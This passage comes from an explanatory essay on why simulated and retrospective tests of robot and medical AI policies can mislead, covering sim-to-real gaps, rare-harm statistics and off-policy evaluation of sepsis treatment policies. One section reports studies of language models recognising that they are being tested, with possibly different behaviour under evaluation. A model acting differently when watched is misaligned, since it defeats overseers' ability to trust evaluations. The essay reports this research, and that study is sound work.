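Policies can also fail without exploiting a reward. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a video of a real tabletop scene into a simulated copy. The researchers trained a two-armed robot to open a bin, drop in a cup and close the lid by imitating 1,000 simulated demonstrations. The policy succeeded in 97 percent of simulated runs and in none of the real ones.

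In the same work, Ranawaka and colleagues fine-tuned a general-purpose robot policy, π0.5, to put a marker in a drawer. A version trained on simulated demonstrations succeeded 60 percent of the time in simulation and 20 percent in reality. A version trained on real demonstrations succeeded 20 percent of the time in simulation and 60 percent in reality. A developer with only the simulated scores would have picked the version that succeeded a third as often in reality. Testing in simulation had in effect given an advantage to the version trained there.

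### Varying the simulator on purpose

One way to narrow the gap is to make the simulator more accurate. Engineers can measure a robot's friction, masses and delays and enter the values. They can also train a neural network on the differences between simulated and real movements, then add its output to the simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues mention a fast quadrotor for which such a network supplied aerodynamic forces missing from the equations. However, a learned correction is reliable only near the movements it was trained on, and a newly trained policy may move differently.

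Domain randomisation compensates for a simulator's inaccuracy by repeatedly drawing new values for friction, mass, delay, lighting and other settings during training, so the policy has to cope with all of them. If the real values lie within the ranges used, the real world is one more variation of a task the policy already handles. Roboticists have used the method to train dexterous robot hands, four-legged robots that walk over rough ground and drones that race at champion level. In one version, the ranges widen automatically as the policy succeeds.

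Randomizing a simulator's settings covers only the variation those settings can represent. Varying the mass and friction of a rigid cup never produces a cup that bends, and varying insulin sensitivity across virtual patients never simulates an afternoon of exercise. Designers also have to choose the ranges and decide which settings vary together. A worn joint may be both loose and slow, for example, and drawing the two settings independently will rarely produce that combination. Very wide ranges can hurt performance, since a policy that must work at every level of friction may be clumsy at the actual one.

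Ranawaka and colleagues tried something similar on the bin task by varying the shape and appearance of the objects. They kept the total at 1,000 demonstrations and split them between the original objects and one, three or nine variants.

| Variants added | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 0% |
| 1 | 98% | 9% |
| 3 | 98% | 45% |
| 9 | 97% | 28% |

The variants clearly improved real success, which rose from 0 to 45 percent, but the simulated score on the original objects barely changed. The developers could not have used that score to choose among the four policies or to predict that even the best would fail in more than half of real runs.

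Another option is to change the real task. Aljalbout and colleagues suggest limiting a robot's speed when it first leaves the simulator, because a slow robot is less sensitive to errors in the simulated forces and delays. Their general recipe for transfer ends with testing the policy on the real machine, adjusting the simulator to match what happened, and training again. With a medical algorithm, each round of testing would expose patients to a policy that its developers expect to correct.

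### Language models that recognise a test

A language model can make a test misleading by recognising it. For example, a program designed to question patients might pick up cues that the patients in a test are simulated. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier working on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 (0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation). *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, finds that the ability depends more on instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) than on size. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model might behave well because of the test, or badly because it detects that its actions have no consequences. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language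 Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models which remark that they are in a test behave much as they otherwise would. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Given this mixed evidence, developers should probably check whether their model can tell simulated patients from real ones, and put less weight on the simulated results if it can.

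### Correlation and rank

Roboticists usually judge a simulator by running several policies both in it and in reality. Let $x_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $y_i$ its simulated success rate, for $N$ policies. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

The correlation equals 1 when the points $(x_i, y_i)$ lie exactly on a rising straight line. Values near 0 mean that the simulated rates are of little use for predicting the real ones. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, where the policies had learned to slide along walls, the correlation for success rates was 0.18. Retuning the simulator's settings raised it to 0.844.

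The other common measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), concerns the order of the policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \max_j \Big( |x_i - x_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[(y_i < y_j) \ne (x_i < x_j)\big] \Big)$$

For each policy, the formula finds the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It takes the largest difference in real performance among those misranked pairs, then averages the results over all policies. Confusing a good policy with a bad one therefore raises the score much more than confusing two nearly equal ones. A score of 0 means that the simulator never misorders two policies whose real performance differs.

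Across seven tasks and five policies, Ranawaka and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.911 and a mean MMRV of 0.018, both very good results. The policies had learned from real data, so none had an advantage from training in the simulator. The rates for some individual tasks look less reassuring. Each row of this table lists the policies in the same order in both columns.

| Task | Real success (%) | Simulated success (%) | r | MMRV |
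|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a bowl and cup on a plate | 100, 100, 40 | 34, 64, 0 | 0.883 | 0 |
| Put a marker in a drawer | 48, 60, 32 | 4, 20, 0 | 0.915 | 0 |
| Throw a cup in a bin | 20, 48, 0 | 0, 4, 0 | 0.910 | 0.067 |
| Clear a table | 0, 40, 0, 8, 16 | 12, 36, 0, 28, 28 | 0.810 | 0.016 |
| Put a marker in a cup | 40, 92, 28, 88, 88 | 40, 88, 28, 88, 80 | 0.995 | 0.008 |

On the stacking task, a policy that never failed in reality succeeded in only 34 percent of simulated runs, yet the correlation is 0.883 and the MMRV is 0. The two policies that were perfect in reality differ by 30 points in simulation, but this does not affect the MMRV because their real success rates are equal. On the bin task, the first and third policies tie at 0 in simulation, but the third is 20 points worse in reality. This violation counts as 0.20 for the third policy and nothing for the others, so the average,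 the MMRV, is 0.067.

A correlation based on three policies is also weak evidence. If the real and simulated rates were unrelated and normally distributed, three policies would still give a correlation of 0.883 or more about one time in six. The correlation depends on the simulator as well as the task. When Ranawaka and colleagues ran the same policies in PolaRiS, another system for copying real scenes, the mean correlation was more than 0.59 lower, and on two tasks it was negative.

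Neither $r$ nor MMRV measures whether the simulated rates are close to the real ones. Halving every simulated rate leaves $r$ unchanged, and any change to the simulated rates that preserves their order leaves MMRV unchanged. Suppose three insulin policies cause severe low blood sugar in 1, 2 and 3 percent of patients, and a simulator gives rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 percent. The correlation is exactly 1 and the MMRV is 0, although the simulator understates the harm tenfold. A developer could safely use this simulator to choose the best of the three policies, but would need to know the policy's actual rate of severe low blood sugar to decide whether it is safe enough for a first patient.

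The direction of the error also matters. On the stacking task, the simulated rates were far too low, which in medicine might delay a useful policy. On the table-clearing task, they were mostly too high, with one policy at 28 percent in simulation and 8 percent in reality. Such an error could let an unsafe policy through.

Ranawaka and colleagues brought the simulated and real rates closer together by starting the simulated runs with part of the task already done. On the stacking task, the simulated rates rose to 64, 80 and 24 percent, and the correlation rose to 0.961. But this compares part of a task in simulation with the whole task in reality, so it doesn't show that the simulator became more accurate. The method is more useful for finding the step where a policy fails.

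Simulated and real results do sometimes agree. Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Anchored Policies*, tested a policy for picking up objects in a simulator with crude graphics but 915 different objects. It succeeded in 79.9 percent of simulated runs, and in 83, 79 and 83 percent of runs on three real robots. A competing policy succeeded in 20.9 percent of runs in simulation and 25 percent in reality. Both policies had learned from real demonstrations. On a fourth robot the first policy succeeded in only 70 percent of runs, which the researchers attribute to the arm's short reach. The simulated test seems to have used a gripper without an arm, so reach could not have affected its result. Cui and colleagues also had an evaluator who did not know the simulated scores test four versions of the policy in 250 real runs, and the results agreed well with those scores. Real runs were still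 needed to establish this agreement, and the fourth robot shows that it may not hold on other machines.

Some newer simulators learn to predict video from recordings of real robots. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) report a strong correlation between success in such a simulator and success in reality in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*. They conclude that the simulator reflects the relative performance of policies. This supports using it to choose between policies more than it supports a claim about their safety.

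For a decision about safety, a more useful quantity is one that Yang and colleagues propose. It is the probability that the real success rate $S_{\text{real}}$ exceeds a chosen threshold $c$, given the simulated rate $S_{\text{sim}}$:

$$P(S_{\text{real}} > c \mid S_{\text{sim}}) \propto P(S_{\text{sim}} \mid S_{\text{real}} > c)\, P(S_{\text{real}} > c)$$

Calculating it requires knowing how simulated scores are distributed among policies whose real performance exceeds the threshold. That takes a collection of policies with known real performance. Yang and colleagues left the measurement to later experiments, and no such collection exists yet for most medical algorithms.

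### Correcting a simulated rate with real runs

If a few real runs are possible, developers can use them to correct the level. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their version of this method SureSim. They run the policy many times in simulation. They also take a smaller number of situations and run each one twice, in simulation and in reality. In its simplest form the estimate is

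$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

where $f$ is a simulated result, $Y$ a real one, $N$ the number of simulated runs and $n$ the number of pairs. The first term is the simulated average, and the second is the simulator's average error with its sign reversed. However biased the simulator is, the bias enters both terms and cancels.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 70 percent of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 further situations, each run both ways, it succeeds 33 times in simulation and 25 times in reality. The average difference is $(25 - 33)/50 = -0.16$, so the corrected estimate is 54 percent. The developers could also have ignored the simulator and reported the 25 real successes in 50 runs, which is 50 percent with a standard error of 0.071. The correction is worthwhile only if its own standard error is smaller:

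$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(Y - f)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 simulated runs, the first part is only 0.00021. The second depends on how often the two results in a pair disagree. If they disagree in 10 of the 50 pairs, the simulator must have wrongly predicted success in 9 and failure in 1. The variance of the differences is then $10/50 - 0.16^2 \approx 0.174$, and the standard error is about 0.061, modestly better than the 0.071 from the real runs alone. If they disagree in 24 pairs, split 16 to 8, the variance is about 0.454 and the standard error 0.096. The estimate is still 54 percent, but it is less precise than the one from the real runs alone. With these totals, unrelated results would disagree in about 25 pairs, so a simulator that disagrees in 24 adds almost nothing but noise to the estimate.

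The remedy is to give a poor simulator less weight. Multiplying every $f$ in the formula by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 leaves the estimate unbiased if $\lambda$ is fixed in advance. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the real runs. In the example with 10 disagreements, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.64 and reduces the standard error to 0.056. With 24 disagreements, it is about 0.04, and the result is almost the same as with the real runs alone.

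Developers who choose the simulator's weight from the same few pairs risk overconfidence. Badithela and colleagues tested an existing method that sets the weight this way, using the observed correlation. In their experiments, its intervals could miss the true value more often as the number of simulations grew. SureSim gives the simulator full weight and uses intervals that are valid for small samples. A hedged version combines these intervals with one from the real runs alone.

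The possible savings are limited. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the simulated and real results of the same policy in the same situation. With unlimited simulation and the ideal weight, the variance falls to $1 - \rho^2$ times its value without the simulator, so a correlation of 0.5 can save at most a quarter of the real runs. This $\rho$ describes one policy across many situations, whereas the $r$ of the previous tables describes many policies on one task. A simulator can have a high $r$ and a low $\rho$ if it ranks policies well but can't predict which runs will fail.

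Badithela and colleagues found roughly this pattern of savings with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They tested one policy, which had learned only to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, on the other objects. The correlation was 0.72. With 60 pairs and 700 more simulations, the 90 percent confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved a little over a quarter of the real trials. With a general-purpose policy and four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was about a fifth.

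They then dropped the hardest of the four starting positions. The policy now succeeded with most objects, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. The correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped, even though the robot, policy and simulator were unchanged. A simulator that is informative about a varied group of patients might likewise be useless within the narrow group admitted to a cautious first trial.

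All of this assumes that the pairs are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the policy. If developers run the pairs in a tidy laboratory and then deploy the robot in a crowded kitchen, they will not have measured the gap between the simulation and the kitchen. Badithela and colleagues met the assumption only approximately. They treated their 120 objects as representative of the real world and drew the extra simulated objects from another collection, after removing kinds that had no real counterpart.

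A more basic obstacle in medicine is that the correction pairs simulations with real patients treated by the algorithm, so it can't be used to justify treating the first patients. It could make better use of the first supervised patients' results by combining them with simulations of the same patients, but the corrected rate would then apply only to supervised use.

### Harms too rare to count

The examples so far have involved failures common enough to appear in 50 runs. For rare harms, even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. If the chance of harm in each run is $p$, the chance of no harm in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

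$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if an event doesn't occur in $n$ runs, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$. For the 16 patients in the RL-DITR trial, this gives 19 percent, slightly above the exact figure of 17. If the event doesn't occur in 300 patients, its risk could still be as high as 1 percent, and ruling out a risk of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients. The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that the policy stays the same. Days from the same patient are correlated, so thirty days of data from each of ten patients provide less evidence than one day from each of 300. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again when developers change the policy.

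Extra simulation does not get round this limit. A real harm either also occurs in the matching simulated run or it doesn't, so

$$P(\text{real harm}) \le P(\text{simulated harm}) + P(\text{real harm without simulated harm})$$

More simulation makes the first term on the right more precise, but only pairs can bound the second. If 50 pairs contain no case in which the simulator missed a harm, then by the rule of three such cases could still occur in up to 6 percent of runs. The standard error formula is misleading here because the differences across 50 harmless pairs have no variance, which makes the correction look perfectly precise.

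Developers of driverless cars sometimes simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and then reweight the results. This makes rare crashes easier to study, but the weights depend on how common those situations really are. Badithela and colleagues note that the real mix of situations is hard to reproduce in a simulator, and that the resulting guarantees can be biased.

Driverless cars show how much real-world evidence it takes to assess the risk of a rare harm. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one road death for every 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, and would have none only about 22 percent of the time. If the test allowed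 for some deaths, the same fleet would need about 2 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing that it was safer.

Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports figures from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, for 271 million miles without a driver. According to the company, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%. Together these figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. With that many crashes, chance could move the reduction by only about three percentage points. Human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a firm comparison of deaths.

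An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar result. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The main uncertainty now is whether the two groups are comparable. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. A crash rate from one city may also not apply in another. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.

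This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the roads where they operate, but none of it existed when the first driverless car carried a passenger. A medical algorithm also lacks this kind of evidence before its first patient, and most will never be used on a scale comparable to Waymo's 271 million miles.

Developers can partly make up for the rarity of severe events by counting milder, more common ones. Injury crashes are far more frequent than deaths, and glucose readings below 70 mg/dL are far more frequent than seizures. But the ratio of mild to severe events may differ between an algorithm and a person. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives a larger reduction for serious crashes than the 82 percent for all injury crashes, so the milder event understated the benefit. An insulin policy that usually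 dosed well but occasionally gave far too much could show the opposite pattern, with fewer mild lows than a doctor's dosing but more severe ones.

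## Estimating a new policy from recorded decisions

Few treatments have a simulator as well studied as the one for insulin. Gazi and colleagues count the lack of faithful simulators among the main obstacles to using reinforcement learning in health care. But hospitals have large archives of clinicians' decisions and what followed, so developers of medical algorithms often test on these records where a roboticist would use a simulator.

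Much of the research on this method concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs. Intensive care clinicians treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels), but they disagree about the doses. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, studied the problem using the records of 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital. Every four hours, their policy chose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, for 25 possible treatments.

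Each record contains only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. If a patient received a lot of fluid and died, the record cannot show whether less fluid would have saved them. Off-policy evaluation estimates what would have happened by using the outcomes of patients who were in a similar state but received less fluid. The accuracy of the estimate is therefore limited by how many such patients there are and how similar they are to the first one.

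### Reweighting past patients

Importance sampling gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. For $N$ patients, the estimated value of the new policy $\pi_e$ is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $R_n$ is patient $n$'s total reward and $\pi_b$ is the clinicians' policy. Each fraction compares how likely the new policy and the clinicians were to choose treatment $a_t$ in state $s_t$. If the new policy always picks one treatment per state, a patient who received anything else, even once, has a weight of zero.

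Suppose ten patients each went through two decisions. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, so the estimate is a survival rate.

| Patient | Clinicians' chance of choosing the recommended treatment | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, then 0.5 | 2.5 | Survived |
| B | 0.5, then 0.5 | 4 | Survived |
| C | 0.1, then 0.2 | 50 | Died |
| Seven others | Received a different treatment at least once | 0 | Irrelevant |

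The formula gives $(2.5 + 4)/10$, or 65 percent survival. If patient C had lived, it would have given 565 percent. Weighted importance sampling avoids impossible rates by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, but it introduces some bias in small samples. One patient still determines the result, because the weighted estimate is 11.5 percent if C dies and 100 percent if C lives.

The effective sample size expresses how many equally weighted patients would carry the same information:

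$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

It equals $N$ when all the weights are equal. In the example it is about 1.3.

Weights can be just as uneven in real data. Gottesman and colleagues tested a learned sepsis policy on 3,855 patients and found that on average only 25 had a weight above zero. Patients went through 13 decisions on average, and even if clinicians chose the recommended treatment half of the time, they would do so 13 times in a row for only one patient in 8,192. The few patients whose treatment matched the policy throughout mostly had short stays, with an average of 3.7 decisions. A policy that always copied the clinicians' most common choice still matched only 167 patients.

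Newer kinds of policy have the same problem. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report an effective sample size of 1.9 out of 500 patients for a policy based on a language model. Even with extreme ratios capped, one patient carried two thirds of the total weight.

Patients whose recorded treatment matches the new policy may also be healthier than the rest. A policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors matches only patients who received neither, and clinicians withhold both mainly from people who are doing well. Gottesman and colleagues found that, under one weighted estimator, never treating sepsis appeared to beat both the clinicians and the learned policy.

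Developers also don't know $\pi_b$. Clinicians don't record the probability with which they chose a dose, so developers have to estimate it from the same records. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) shows that poorly calibrated estimates can make the evaluation highly inaccurate, even in a simple navigation task. Errors also multiply across decisions, so if the estimated probabilities are 20 percent too low at each of 13 decisions, the patient's importance weight will be about 18 times too large.

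### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't need whole treatment courses that match. It estimates a function $Q(s, a)$, the total reward to expect if a patient in state $s$ receives treatment $a$ now and the new policy makes every later decision. The procedure has five steps:

1. Cut each record into single decisions, each with a state $s$, a treatment $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
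2. Start with a $Q$ that is zero everywhere.
3. For each decision, compute a target, $y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi_e(s'))$. This is the reward that followed in the record, plus the current estimate of what the new policy would earn from the next state onwards.
4. Fit a model, often a neural network, that predicts $y$ from $s$ and $a$. The fitted model is the new $Q$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until $Q$ settles, then average $Q(s_0, \pi_e(s_0))$ over the patients' starting states $s_0$.

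If the only reward is for survival at the end, the first round predicts it from the last decision, the second round from the last two, and so on back to admission. The method can combine one patient's first day with another patient's second day, so it uses far more of the data than importance sampling. But its accuracy depends on the fitted model. When the new policy picks a treatment that patients in that state rarely received, $Q$ is an extrapolation, and each round builds on the previous round's extrapolations.

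Developers sometimes skip fitted Q-evaluation and report the $Q$ that the algorithm learned while searching for the best policy. That search favours treatments whose value it overestimates, much as training in a simulator favours policies that benefit from the simulator's errors. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) compared the two methods on the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. Across about 450 training runs, the learned $Q$ gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as fitted Q-evaluation did.

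### What the records must contain

Both methods need overlap, which means clinicians must sometimes have chosen each treatment that the new policy might choose in the same state, so $\pi_b(a \mid s) > 0$ whenever $\pi_e(a \mid s) > 0$. Hospital data violate this most for the sickest patients, nearly all of whom receive aggressive treatment. Gottesman and colleagues' algorithms tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severe cases, because many of those patients had died despite treatment and the data contained almost no untreated ones to show that withholding it would be worse. The few untreated patients may also be misleading. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) mentions critical patients whose families had decided to stop treatment, and omits off-policy evaluation as too unreliable for sepsis.

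The methods also assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. An unrecorded influence of this kind is a confounder. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the data, but a doctor at the bedside can see that 50 of them are sicker. The doctor gives a drug to 40 of those 50 and to 10 of the others. The drug lowers the risk of death from 60 to 50 percent in the sicker group and from 20 to 10 percent in the healthier one. In the records, 21 of the 50 treated patients die and 14 of the 50 untreated ones, so the drug looks harmful even though it lowers the risk in both groups. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

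No statistical test can establish that a database contains every confounder. Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians what they look at when they decide. Developers can also lose recorded information when they compress a patient's history into a simple state. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups with a standard clustering method and learned a policy on those groups. When they repeated this with different random starting points for the clustering, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26 percent of treatment choices, although the patients and the learning algorithm were the same.

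### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over these methods began in 2018 with *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues. They trained a sepsis policy, the AI Clinician, on 17,083 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III, with 750 patient states, 25 treatments and four-hour steps. The policy gained 100 points if a patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. They evaluated it on 79,073 admissions from other American hospitals, using weighted importance sampling. The AI Clinician scored 84.5 and the clinicians 56.9. Leaving discounting aside, 84.5 points correspond to about 8 percent mortality, roughly half of the 16.4 percent who died in hospital. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses had been close to the AI Clinician's recommendations. Imperial College London publicised the work in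 Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

The comparison of doses was weak evidence. Earlier that year Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had drawn the same kind of graph for a learned policy, a random policy and a policy of never treating. In all three graphs, mortality was lowest where the actual dose matched the recommended one. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and the researchers had grouped the doses in a way that made most recommendations small. The patients whose doses were far from the recommended ones were therefore mainly the sickest.

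In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the main estimate, pointing out that in the published results a policy of giving no drugs also usually scored above the clinicians. In their view, importance sampling failed to evaluate the AI Clinician on hard cases, because a patient who died after standard treatment lowered the clinicians' score but had little effect on the score of a policy that would have chosen a different treatment. They also objected to the four-hour steps. Vasopressors act almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within one step. The averaged record then shows a patient with normal blood pressure receiving a vasopressor, and a policy could learn that this is good practice.

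Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the system was a proof of concept, nowhere near ready to direct treatment. They agreed that the no-drug policy's score reflected only the healthiest patients, but denied that this explained the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors more often than clinicians gave them. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had built a different model, using data from only 5,366 patients, and had illustrated its faults with a single patient.

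These objections to the re-creation are fair, but they don't address the ungraded cases. If a policy recommends anything unusual for the sickest patients, including more drugs, their cases can go ungraded. Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment. In the other 237 it was 5 percent or fewer, and two such decisions in a row multiply the weight of a patient whose treatment matched both recommendations by at least 400. They also showed that their patient model reproduced overall mortality almost exactly, at 22.47 percent against 22.5, but that simulation followed the clinicians' policy, so it didn't test the model's predictions under the AI Clinician's policy.

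Both sides wanted prospective tests, but progress has been slow. In a first study, XP1, investigators showed the system's recommendations for batches of patient data to off-duty intensive care clinicians. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which doctors saw the system's recommended doses in 24 patient scenarios. Neither study used the recommendations to treat patients. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a planned bedside study in four British intensive care units, as preparation for a large randomised trial, and lists it as not yet enrolling. The study was due to end in June 2023, but the registry data date from February of that year and give its status as unknown. Eight years after publication, the estimate of 84.5 has therefore still not been tested on patients.

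### Time bins that reverse cause and effect

The objection to four-hour steps applied to many other systems. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 of policies learned from health records, and 43 of them had grouped the data into regular time intervals, or bins. Only three of the 50 studies had tested their policy in a prospective human trial: RL-DITR, with 16 patients, a controller for deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease, and a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery. Two more had used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on recorded data alone.

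Frost and colleagues measured how binning affects the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on continuous insulin. They looked for pairs in which a high glucose reading preceded an increase in insulin, or a low reading preceded a decrease. The median delay before clinicians responded was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one.

Suppose the data are grouped into one-hour bins, a reading of 14 mmol/L arrives at 10:10, and a nurse raises the insulin rate at 10:24. To keep a policy from using future information, researchers are advised to pair the treatment in each bin with the observations from the bin before. The insulin increase is then paired with the normal glucose from 9:00 to 10:00, and the high reading appears after it, as if the extra insulin had raised the patient's glucose. This reversal affected more than 70 percent of the pairs, and wider bins made it more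 common. Averaging also hid many high and low readings and merged separate insulin changes into one.

To test whether this matters, Frost and colleagues ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients from an open-source copy of the UVA/Padova simulator. They trained a moderately good controller to act as the clinician, had it make decisions at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours, and recorded 10 million time steps. They then trained three learning algorithms on the original recording and on three altered versions of it. One version treated every 10 minutes as a separate decision, and the other two used bins of 2 or 4 hours. They trained each algorithm 50 times on each version and tested the resulting policies on six virtual patients who were not in the training data.

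When trained on the original timings, the two algorithms designed to improve on their data clearly beat the simulated clinician. With 4-hour bins, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and up to 60 percent worse than when trained on the original timings. Fitted Q-evaluation didn't reveal this, because on the binned data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as the policies achieved. Its predictions on the original data were reasonably accurate. The binned evaluation data had cause and effect reversed in the same way as the training data, so the estimates contained the same errors as the policies.

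The size of the effect may differ in hospitals. The simulated clinician acted at random times, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates, and real records contain many more measurements from which a policy might recover the lost order. Still, the experiment offered a rare chance to compare the retrospective estimate with the truth, and the error was in the dangerous direction. The glucose-control policy for use after heart surgery, which had a higher estimated reward than the clinicians, also learned from data in one-hour bins. Testing it on an external group cannot expose this fault if researchers bin that group's records in the same way.

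### Lower bounds as a rule for deployment

A cautious developer can base the decision on a lower bound $L$ instead of the estimate itself. $L$ is calculated so that the new policy's true value is at least $L$ with probability $1 - \delta$, and the developer deploys the policy only if $L$ exceeds the value of current care. If the assumptions hold and current care's value is known, the chance of approving a policy worse than current care is at most $\delta$.

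For importance sampling with rewards between 0 and 1, one simple bound is

$$L = \hat V - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of patients and $b$ the largest possible weight. Suppose clinicians choose the recommended treatment half of the time. With three decisions per patient, $b$ is 8. An estimated survival of 90 percent from 1,000 patients then has a 95 percent lower bound of only 59 percent. With 13 decisions, $b$ is 8,192, and bringing the margin down to five points would take about 40 billion patients.

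Because strict bounds require so much data, developers often use approximate ones. Komorowski and colleagues used bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the same patients and calculates the bound from the spread of the results. They acknowledged that these intervals may be biased. With few effective patients, the intervals can be much too narrow. If patient C in the earlier example had lived, all three patients with any weight would have survived. Every new sample that included any of them would then give 100 percent survival, so the lower bound would also be 100 percent.

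Choosing among many policies also risks overestimating the chosen one. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models and kept the one with the highest lower bound. As with scores in a simulator, the highest of 500 bounds is likely to be too high. Testing the chosen model on new patients, as they did, deals with this particular problem.

More data cannot fix a violated assumption, and Rhee's stroke study shows how convincing the result can look. Rhee's policy chose drugs to prevent further clots, and its reward depended mainly on the patient's disability after three months. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated that it outperformed the physicians by 0.0069 (95 percent interval 0.0001 to 0.014), so it would have narrowly passed the rule. When the reward also penalised early deterioration, the estimated gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The result also passed a standard check for unrecorded confounders.

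However, disability after a stroke depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. A model using only information from before treatment explained 70 percent of the variation in disability. Rhee therefore rewarded the policy only for outcomes better than this model predicted, and corrected the penalty for deterioration in the same way. The gain fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). The correction may also remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect, but if the original gain had been entirely real, about 0.0076 would have remained. Most of the apparent improvement seems to have come from differences between patients rather than better treatment.

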